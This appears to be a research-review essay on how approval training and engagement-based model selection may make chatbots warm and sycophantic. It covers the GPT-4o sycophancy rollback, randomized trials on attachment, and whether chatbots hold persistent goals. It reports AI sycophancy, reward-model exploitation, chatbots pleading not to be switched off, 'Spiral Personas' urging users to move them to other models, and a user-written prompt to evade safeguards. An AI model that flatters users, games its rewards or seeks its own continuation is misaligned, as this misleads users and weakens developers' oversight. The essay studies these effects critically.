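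The tests also influenced how Meta trained later versions. When Nie and colleagues compared two reinforcement learning methods, the one they adopted gave 1.52% more breadth. Some gains came from changes other than the manner of reply. Letting characters generate images on request added 1.7% to breadth, and the model updates were not the only cause of the growth in engagement over the whole period.

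Version 12 showed that a model can score well on single replies without making people use the product more. On messages from real users, the reward model scored Version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. But in the A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The training had exploited errors in the reward model. Meta then treated win rates above 65% as a warning and reduced the model's heavy use of emojis, and engagement rose again with the next versions.

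Nie and colleagues also found that a model that predicts thumbs-up reactions is a poor reward for reinforcement learning. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so the predictor favors flattery. They used it only to help choose example replies for the chatbot to imitate. The share of replies with a positive sentiment still rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions. This rise would be expected if engagement tests favored warmth, but Meta was also training the chatbot to refuse and lecture less, which could have had the same effect.

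### When two levels of training favor different behavior

So far, selection between models has mostly added to the effects of approval training. It could also favor behavior that approval training discourages, such as reply B in the example, which fewer users like but which brings more users back.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this in simple simulations. The paper calls an incentive for a behavior "present" if the behavior would improve performance. The incentive is "hidden" if the learning method doesn't respond to it, and "revealed" if the method would learn the behavior given enough training. A system may fail to pursue even a revealed incentive, for instance because the behavior is too hard to learn.

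In one simulation, a program repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point immediately and raised it by one point in the next round, so a program that always cooperated scored half a point more per round than one that always defected. But the learning method used only the current round's reward, and the program learned to defect, as the researchers intended.

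The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training. It ran many copies of the program, periodically replaced the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, and randomly varied their learning settings. Large populations often ended up cooperating, even though the inner learning method still optimized only the current reward. Programs that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier choices and scored better, so the outer loop copied them.

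A second simulation involved a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw used the service more. The recommender's task was only to predict clicks, and the outer loop scored it on the same measure. Yet with the outer loop, users' interests and the mix of people using the service changed more. The recommender could become more accurate either by predicting people better or by ending up with users who were easier to predict.

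These results show that selection among models can bring out an effect on users that reply-level training ignores, but not that this has happened in a chatbot. The outer loop copied the weights of successful programs directly, which preserved their advantages in full, and it could repeat this many times. A company that compares a handful of models every few months has far fewer chances to find one that brings users back more often but gets less approval. There may also be little to gain from such a tradeoff if the replies people like usually bring them back anyway.

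As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the programs between copies of the environment, so that no program benefited from its own earlier choices. This mostly worked in the simple simulations but not in the recommender. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to move test users between versions every day, but the developer then couldn't measure how well any one version brings people back.

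A short horizon was not a complete safeguard either. One standard learning method, set to consider only the current reward, kept cooperating in three of five runs even without an outer loop. Its choice usually matched the one it had made in the previous round, so it credited cooperation with rewards that the earlier choice had earned.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's best-known mistake with flattery involved both rewards for individual replies and a choice between candidate models. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company rolled out a new version of GPT-4o. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

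The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked useful when tested separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback probably made the problem worse because it can favor agreeable replies.

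The automated tests before release generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of these tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

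OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change should reduce flattery that people soon tire of. It may do nothing about attachment, because a bond with a chatbot can keep people satisfied for a long time.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives more detail about the choice of model, based on interviews for the New York Times with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. Turley told the reporters on the record that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial inside OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become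 an important measure.

The accounts of the test results and the internal warning come from unnamed employees. Engineers had created many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, but OpenAI still chose HH.

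OpenAI, however, says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never became a formal test result, but they give different impressions of how specific the warning was.

OpenAI's account also doesn't mention HH or say how much return visits mattered. It lists "usage patterns" among its A/B test measures, along with thumbs-up clicks and preferences between two replies. So OpenAI confirms that it released the model because test users liked it, but the claim that they also returned to it more often comes only from unnamed employees.

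OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, which employees called GG, and described its replies as "more balanced". But Altman had written that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" were too sycophantic, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries include GG among those updates. They report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

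HH did well with test users but lasted only a few days with the public. After complaints on social media, OpenAI removed the most obvious flattery but left a milder form in place because it came with improvements the company wanted. A developer that selects models for return rates also selects for test scores and public reaction, so the model that stays in use is a compromise among all three.

User preferences had shaped GPT-4o before this update. A blog post by ziyunli, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, quotes several passages from the Wall Street Journal story of the same title by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025). In them, people involved in the training say that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests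 of science and reasoning. But the model was so successful with users that engineers kept relying on the same signals for later updates, despite warnings from some staff. If this is right, OpenAI's later models could inherit GPT-4o's appeal to users through the training method, even if GPT-4o's exact personality was an accident.

### Changes in warmth after GPT-5

GPT-5, the new default from August 2025, was less sycophantic. OpenAI claims that the model cut sycophantic replies by more than two thirds, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*. Three days before the launch, OpenAI said in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came to do. It also said it looked at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful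 to them.

However, someone who comes back every evening for company counts the same in a return rate as someone who comes back with another spreadsheet problem. A company that chooses models by their return rates will favor both usefulness and attachment, unless it measures attachment separately and corrects for it.

Many users found GPT-5 cold, and Altman admitted that OpenAI had botched the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). Within the month, the company announced that GPT-5 would use small friendly phrases such as "Good question" and said these were not flattery (Ensonhaber, *ChatGPT artık kullanıcılara iltifat etmeye başlayacak*).

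Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI could have pursued that goal without making the model warmer, for example through faster replies or new features. But if warmer versions bring more people back, a team that judges versions by daily use will tend to choose them.

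Also in October, Altman said publicly that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT more like a friend again. Users could soon choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". OpenAI added the settings for warmth and enthusiasm in December, as Ratnam reported in *New ChatGPT Personality Settings Allow Users to Adjust Warmth, Enthusiasm, Emoji Use* (2025). These let users make part of the choice themselves, but the company still decides how warm the model is for anyone who doesn't change them.

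The changes in 2026 have gone in different directions. In March, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, then ChatGPT's most widely used model, after users complained that it talked to them as if they were in a crisis. The Indian Express' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to cut ‘cringe’ replies and improve answer quality* gives "Stop. Take a breath." as an example of what the company wanted to reduce. Later that month, another update cut back on teasers at the end of replies, such as an offer to reveal three more things. TechRadar's *ChatGPT jugé “trop robotique”* (2026) describes these teasers as designed to prolong the conversation. If OpenAI had been selecting only for longer conversations, it would have had little reason to reduce them.

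On October 29, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6's replies shorter and less flattering for free users and subscribers to the cheaper Go plan. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers did not change. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had removed most of the detailed style rules from its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, and said that tone should adapt to each person's preferences. On the same day, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued the company. She alleges that it concealed features that make ChatGPT sycophantic to keep people, including minors, on the platform.

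Meta is more open than OpenAI about what it selects for, since Nie and colleagues publish their engagement measures and each version's gains. The 2026 reports about ChatGPT describe how OpenAI changed its replies, but not which measures it used to choose the new versions. Without those measures, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI accepted fewer return visits to reduce flattery, or found that less flattery brought more people back.

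## Does a warmer chatbot make people more attached to it?

Approval training could make chatbots warm without making anyone attached to them. If warmth causes attachment, the same people would have become less attached to a colder chatbot. The best test is to randomly assign people to warmer and colder versions and follow them for several weeks. Randomized experiments lasting a single conversation are less informative because they capture a first impression, and a bond takes time to form. Comparisons of what users wrote before and after a company altered a chatbot are weaker still, since much else can change at the same time. Surveys of people who already use chatbots for company are common, but they are the weakest evidence on this question.

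### Why surveys of users can't settle the question

MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* describes a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner. Of these, 12% said they had turned to the apps to cope with loneliness, and 14% used them to discuss personal issues and mental health. *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026) surveyed 277 active users to learn how age and attachment style (a person's habitual way of relating to people close to them) shape intimacy with a companion. Such surveys describe who uses companions and how, but they can't show how a chatbot's warmth affects people.

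Loneliness alone could explain a survey finding that users of warm chatbots are much more attached than users of plain ones. In an invented example, 1,000 lonely people and 1,000 others each choose a warm or a plain chatbot. Of the lonely people, 80% choose a warm one, and half become attached whichever kind they use. Of the others, 20% choose a warm one, and 10% become attached whichever kind they use. Then 420 of the 1,000 people with warm chatbots are attached, compared with 180 of the 1,000 with plain ones, even though warmth has no effect on anyone in this example.

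Surveys of only regular users also miss people who tried a warm chatbot, felt nothing and deleted it. Researchers can ask about loneliness and adjust for it, but loneliness may also change with use. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found chatbot use and loneliness linked in both directions. Random assignment avoids these problems because it spreads lonely people roughly evenly across the warm and cold versions.

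### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

The most direct test comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They changed a model's manner by intervening in its internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A *steering vector* is another such list, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the replies in a chosen direction:

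new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

To find the vector, the researchers collected pairs of replies to the same message, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. They then trained the vector so that adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. The number λ sets how much of the vector is added. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, positive values make it seek a relationship, and negative values make it cold and formal.

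"Relationship-seeking" includes warmth, humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of interest in the user. The researchers could have asked for all this in written instructions, but users can talk a model out of its instructions. In simulated conversations where the user demanded a different manner halfway through, models that relied on instructions changed by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a 10-point scale. The steered model changed by less than 0.25 points, though this test used stronger doses than the later trial.

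Kirk and colleagues applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model more relationship-seeking at higher doses, but not noticeably less coherent.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Each person got one dose, and each dose went to 394 to 402 people. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either their emotional lives or British policy, and to talk with a model that either had summaries of their earlier conversations or had no memory of them. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had one session, then answered questions again roughly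 a month later.

The main comparison averages the two warm doses and subtracts the average of the two cold ones:

| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Finds the model engaging | +7.40 |
| Likes the model | +5.44 |
| Finds the model helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Is sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.04 |
| Feels connected and understood | +10.34 |
| Relies on the model | +2.71 |
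| Is comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Sees the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |
| Intends to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

The last row means that the average answer moved by 5.83 points (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 8.46) on a scale from "I will never do this" to "I will certainly do this". The researchers call these differences percentage points, but the result doesn't mean that an extra 5.83% of people decided to find an AI companion. The comparison is with a chatbot that the researchers had made unusually cold, so a company that made an ordinary chatbot slightly warmer should expect a smaller change.

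More relationship-seeking did not always have more effect. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a dose of about 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people recoil when a machine shows too much emotion or claims a life it hasn't lived. They fitted a curve of the form

outcome = a + bλ − cλ² − dλ³

with b, c and d positive. At small positive doses the bλ term dominates and the outcome rises. As λ approaches 1, the squared and cubed terms catch up and pull it down again. The researchers tested only five doses, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain, but the drop from 0.5 to 1 tells against the idea that chatbots become more attaching the warmer they get.

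To see where existing chatbots fall on this curve, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28. If the rating is right, a modest increase in relationship-seeking would move a typical chatbot closer to the peak, and a large increase would move it past the peak.

### Liking, missing and saying goodbye

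In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They had grown a little tired of the warm models and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. A developer who collects ratings after a single conversation would therefore overestimate how much users will enjoy a warm model a month later.

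By contrast, sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all doses, and more steeply at higher doses. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Meanwhile, the feeling of connection and understanding declined, especially with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between "liking" an experience and "wanting" it, which psychologists also study in addiction.

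The researchers classified participants by whether their liking and their sadness rose or fell over the month. In 23.0% of participants, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers call a signal of "dependency formation". They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one. "Dependency" is a strong name for it, because the classification uses only the direction of each trend. Someone who grew slightly bored and was slightly sorry to finish falls into the same group as someone in real distress.

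Because people may not report their feelings accurately, the researchers added a test of behavior. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the model. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Forty-four percent of participants chose to do it, and they had reported more sadness than the rest, averaging 65.6 points against 35.9. But the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average (p = 0.387).

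This null result partly reflects the shape of the curve. Goodbyes were most common at a dose of 0.5, but they were also fairly common at −1. If, to use invented figures, the rate were two points above the middle at 0.5 and −1 and two points below it at 1 and −0.5, the warm and cold averages would be identical even though the dose mattered. Kirk and colleagues found a significant curve of roughly this kind. The curve is hard to interpret because people can say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity as well as attachment. At a dose of −1, 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt more negative toward the model afterwards, about five times the share at other doses.

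The evidence that warmth increases attachment comes mainly from what people said about their feelings. The warm versions made them sadder to stop and more interested in AI companionship, but did not reliably make them give up time for a farewell. The trial can't show whether warmth brings people back by choice, because the researchers paid participants to return. Interest in AI companionship also doesn't show that someone is attached to a particular chatbot.

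Using the warm versions for a month had no measurable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. The topic of conversation mattered about as much as the model's warmth. Talking about personal matters instead of policy raised the intention to seek AI companionship by 7.50 points, more than warmth did. Some of the apparent effect of a warm chatbot in daily life may come from people telling it personal things.

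### An effect that needed no aim in the model

The researchers set how relationship-seeking each version would be, and each participant's level stayed the same for the whole month, whether they were losing interest or already devoted. Half of the participants talked with a model that had no record of them, and giving the model a record made little difference to most outcomes. Even without a record, participants thought the warm versions remembered more about them than the cold ones did.

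A fixed manner of reply was therefore enough to change what people felt and wanted, whether or not the model had a persistent goal. At this step, the selection account depends only on this result. The vector may also have changed how the model spoke of its aims, or even what it tried to do within a conversation, because some of the example pairs used to train the vector dealt with a model's goals and motivations.

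It is less clear which part of the chatbot's manner was responsible. Kirk and colleagues found that the steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, raising its score on sycophancy tests from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher similarly found that warmth training raised agreement with false beliefs. Participants may have responded to the friendliness, the flattery, the model's stories about itself or the combination.

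### Voice and time spent

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that gives the selection account less support. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. The researchers also assigned them to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

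In the first version of their paper (March 2025), Fang and colleagues reported that voice users seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. In the revised version (October 2025), they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The engaging voice comes closest to a warm manner, so this result is a reason not to assume that every friendly feature makes people more attached.

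The ChatGPT trial does not directly contradict the steering-vector trial. An expressive voice is only one part of warmth, and because everyone used ChatGPT, the chatbot's wording probably differed less between groups than it did between Kirk and colleagues' warmest and coldest groups. The ChatGPT trial also had about 327 people in each of the text and voice conditions, so it could have missed a small effect.

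People who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and more dependent, with less human contact and more problematic use, regardless of condition. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the required minimum, so loneliness or dependence may have led them to use it more. To measure the effects of heavy use, researchers would also have to assign the amount of use at random.

### Validation and the wish to return

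Sycophancy can also make people want to use a chatbot again. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond when a chatbot takes their side in a quarrel. The figures below come from the October 2025 preprint; *Science* published a later version in 2026.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 widely used models endorse what a user has done. On general requests for advice, the models did so 47% more often than human advisers. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

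Two randomized experiments then tested the consequences. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict, imagined themselves in it, and saw a chatbot's reply that either endorsed their behavior or agreed with the human judgment that they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. Participants answered on scales of 1 to 7.

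After sycophantic replies, people felt more strongly that they had been right, by 2.04 points in the imagined conflicts and 1.04 in the real ones. They were less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points. But they rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

In the experiment with imagined conflicts, the researchers also varied whether the replies sounded human or machine-like, and the effects of sycophancy persisted in both styles. A chatbot can therefore attract people by endorsing them even if it isn't especially warm. Developers who select models for return visits thus have a reason to keep sycophancy, although people may not act on the intentions they report after one conversation.

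People can also be willing to consult a chatbot again without forming an emotional bond with it, just as they return to a search engine without missing it. Both experiments compared endorsement with disagreement and had no neutral condition. Some of the difference may come from people avoiding a chatbot that told them they were wrong, so the experiments can't show how strongly flattery attracts people by itself.

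### What people miss when a chatbot changes

A sudden change in a chatbot's personality can reveal what its users were attached to, because users who valued only its usefulness should be satisfied with an equally useful replacement. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that the change led users to feel that their companion's identity had ended. This feeling predicted mourning and a lower opinion of the "new" companion.

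De Freitas later compared the Replika change with OpenAI's move to GPT-5 in August 2025. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes the study, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. De Freitas's team classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users of both wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

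These percentages describe posts, and the mix of people who post can change overnight. Upset users have more reason to post on the day of an update than contented ones, and they may post repeatedly. Both updates also removed more than warmth. Replika's users lost a feature some of them had paid for, and ChatGPT's users lost access to several models at once. De Freitas told Boles that the study captures language, not clinical assessments, and that Reddit users are not representative. He suspects that the reactions stem partly from users' own circumstances, such as having fewer friends offline, and partly from the design of the apps.

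The posts show what users were attached to more clearly than why they became attached. ChatGPT kept its name after the change, yet some users wrote as if a person had left. In a small study of posts about GPT-4o, described by The Decoder, posts that presented the switch as forced were more likely to demand rights and fair treatment. But grief was about as common in posts that described no coercion as in those that described a great deal (between 12.9% and 17.1% of posts), so it was probably more than anger about OpenAI's conduct. One user wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui" in rejecting the idea of moving a companion of that name to another model.

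How people react to losing a chatbot also depends on how they interpret the loss. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analyzes online companion communities and concludes that people make sense of an ending according to how much agency they attribute to the companion, how final the loss seems and how human they take the companion to be. Two people could therefore lose the same warm model and react very differently.

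### Whether "attachment" is the right word

Some psychologists think researchers use "attachment" too freely. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The team concludes that people can form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

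In attachment theory, which grew out of research on children and their caregivers, a bond counts as an attachment only if a person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them for comfort in distress, relies on them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and is upset by separation. Enjoying someone's company is not enough, and neither is the one-sided fondness people feel for a television presenter. Addiction also has strict criteria, including loss of control, neglect of other parts of life, and continued use despite harm.

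By this standard, the steering-vector trial measured only part of attachment. It measured sadness at separation and a wish to talk problems over between sessions, which is close to seeking comfort, but not whether the chatbot gave people the confidence to do things elsewhere. De Freitas thinks some users do get this confidence from a chatbot. He told Boles that attachment to an AI can provide security and support that make a person more resilient. A summary of research by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute gives a related reason to keep the word "attachment". People become attached to pets, celebrities and objects, and a chatbot, unlike a celebrity or an object, answers personally, at any hour and with little risk of rejection. In one study it describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked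 it below their human relationships.

A high rating of closeness does not establish all four functions, so Impram and Szabo's objection applies to much of this evidence. Their review also has weaknesses. The records of the original literature search were lost, so the team had to reconstruct and verify its set of studies, which it does not claim is exhaustive. The 12 studies include work on physical robots, and two had not been peer reviewed. The review gives good reason to say that nobody has demonstrated attachment in the full sense, but it is weak evidence that such attachment doesn't occur.

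The case against the term "addiction" is stronger. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of what happens when companion chatbots change or disappear, also finds that the evidence does not establish emotional dependence on them as a clinical disorder. Part of the problem is that scales of "AI dependence" may confuse emotional with practical dependence, according to the scoping review. A programmer who struggles to work without ChatGPT and a widower who talks to it every night could get similar scores.

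The main experimental results would still hold if we called the effect "fondness" instead of "attachment", because Kirk and colleagues asked participants about sadness, understanding and intentions, and the answers changed whatever we call the effect. Cheng and colleagues' finding that validation makes people more willing to return would also hold, and it would still be true that some users grieve when a chatbot's personality changes. But we would have to drop claims that warm chatbots create addicts, or bonds equivalent to those between a child and a parent.

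The selection account does not require those stronger claims. A warm model can gain defenders if warmth makes some people sorrier to lose it, even if most of them would not meet a psychologist's criteria for attachment. A small average effect could matter in a service with hundreds of millions of users, since a campaign needs only a few thousand. But no experiment has yet randomly assigned people a warm or a cold chatbot, taken it away and counted who protested.

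## Do these chatbots carry a goal from one conversation to the next?

Even if a fixed manner of reply is enough to attach people to a chatbot, the chatbots they campaigned for may have had goals of their own. A chatbot has a persistent goal only if it represents an outcome, keeps it across conversations, and adapts its methods to reach it. Much of the evidence that chatbots steer people is relevant to only one of these three conditions.

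A disposition is easy to mistake for a goal because the same weights produce the replies to everyone. If GPT-4o tended to tell lonely users that it would always be there for them, thousands of people would have read similar words on the same evening. The replies would be alike because they came from the same model, though they would look like a campaign. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five models in a task where each participant chose which goals to work on. People explored gradually and differed from one another, while instances of the same model varied little. The task did not involve loyalty, but the result is a reason not to treat similar behavior in many conversations as a sign of a plan.

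### Testing for a goal by changing the consequences

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would choose their actions differently if those actions came to affect the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Its chances of getting the cheese are

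heading right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

heading left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If the ice got worse and the mouse slipped three times out of four, the two results would swap. A mouse that wanted the cheese and had learned about the ice would now head left, while a mouse with only a habit of heading right would keep doing so. Before the change, the two mice behaved identically.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. The finished program generally isn't an agent, because it no longer adapts, but the training process is. If users began to dislike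 warm replies, approval training would make the next version of a chatbot brisker, while the current version would keep giving warm replies.

Language models complicate this, because a model with fixed weights can respond to a change in its text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and had it walk to a goal square one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it picked up the key in only 17% of runs, so the same weights produced different methods for different maps. Its behavior was also partly habitual, since 75% of its wrong moves on the map without a door were toward the useless key.

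The researchers also decoded the model's internal activity and found a rough map showing where it and the goal were, along with plans several moves ahead. So within a task, this model represented an outcome and adapted its actions to reach it. But the goal came from the prompt, and the researchers did not test whether any goal lasted beyond the task.

### What could carry a goal between conversations

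Fixed weights could hold a goal, so that every conversation starts with the same aim, but they don't retain the fact that an approach failed yesterday with a particular user. A model with such a goal might try several ways of keeping someone talking, then start over the next day. To adapt from one conversation to another, it would need a record outside the weights.

Saved memories could carry a goal between conversations, since a goal can be written as text. For example, a note might read, "Anna may cancel. Praise didn't work, so ask about her daughter." A model that wrote such notes, acted on them and revised them could meet all the conditions for a persistent goal without any change to its weights. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes an agent for business software that adapts without changing its language model. The agent changes a record, looks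 for other changes that follow, and writes rules that each have a condition and an effect. It can later add, refine or retire rules. This agent learns how a database behaves, but the same arrangement could store lessons about people, such as how to keep a customer.

Ordinary chatbot memories may carry no goal from one conversation to the next. A note with a user's name, troubles and preferred tone helps the model resume a familiar manner but gives it no outcome to pursue.

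Users also carry text from one conversation to the next themselves. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the conversations of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. One of them asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted the message into many conversations and kept revising it. Other users devised rituals to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot. A pasted message can contain an aim, such as resisting a reset, and the model may pursue it for the rest of that conversation, but the user decides whether to paste it into another one.

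A goal could also carry over more slowly through public text, because pretraining data can include conversations and essays that users post. A later model could learn a character's manner from these texts, and perhaps an aim if many of them describe a character who wants the same thing. It would not learn which methods worked on whom unless people had published that too, and the developer's further training could change whatever it had learned.

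### Chatbots that ask to continue

Some chatbots ask their users to help them survive. A model can produce a convincing plea without a persistent goal when a user tells it that the company is about to switch it off, because models learn from human writing, which is full of characters, including machines, who beg for their lives. People who hold the steering account, however, see these pleas as direct evidence for it.

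Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5% chance that a model has a persistent goal of staying in service. If 90% of models with that goal would plead in this situation, and 60% of those without it would too, a plea raises the chance to only 7.3%. An unprompted plea in a conversation about spreadsheets would be stronger evidence, as would a model trying a different appeal the day after the first one failed. A model's account of its own motives, such as the self-justifying reasoning that Williams, Carroll and colleagues found, is also weak evidence.

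Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) gives more detailed evidence. Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts, many belonging to people who believed their chatbots had awakened. The chatbots had taken on similar personas, or characters, which Lopez calls "Spiral Personas" because they shared an interest in consciousness, mysticism and especially spirals. Users posted on their behalf, and many came to regard them as friends or romantic partners. The personas' texts often called for AI rights. Users and personas also promoted the characters to other people and moved them to other companies' models.

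Lopez found almost nothing of this kind before January 2025, then a surge at the start of April. The vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o. Lopez thinks an update on March 27 is a likelier cause than ChatGPT's new ability to remember past chats, which some users credited. OpenAI released that feature on April 10, after the surge had begun, though it may have tested it on some users earlier. If Lopez is right about the timing, remembering past chats helped sustain these relationships but was not necessary to start them.

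Several of Lopez's observations favor the steering account. Most users did not seem inclined to start such projects on their own, and the idea of moving a persona to another model often came from the chatbot. When moderators removed the posts from ordinary forums, users often set up new forums for them. So the user and the persona together pursued an outcome for months and changed their methods when blocked.

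Together, the user and the chatbot had a persistent goal. But the user opened each new conversation, noticed that the posts had vanished and created the new forum. The wish for the persona to continue may have come from text the model wrote, while much of the memory and persistence came from the user. The chatbot did affect its user, and this effect requires less of the model than the steering account assumes.

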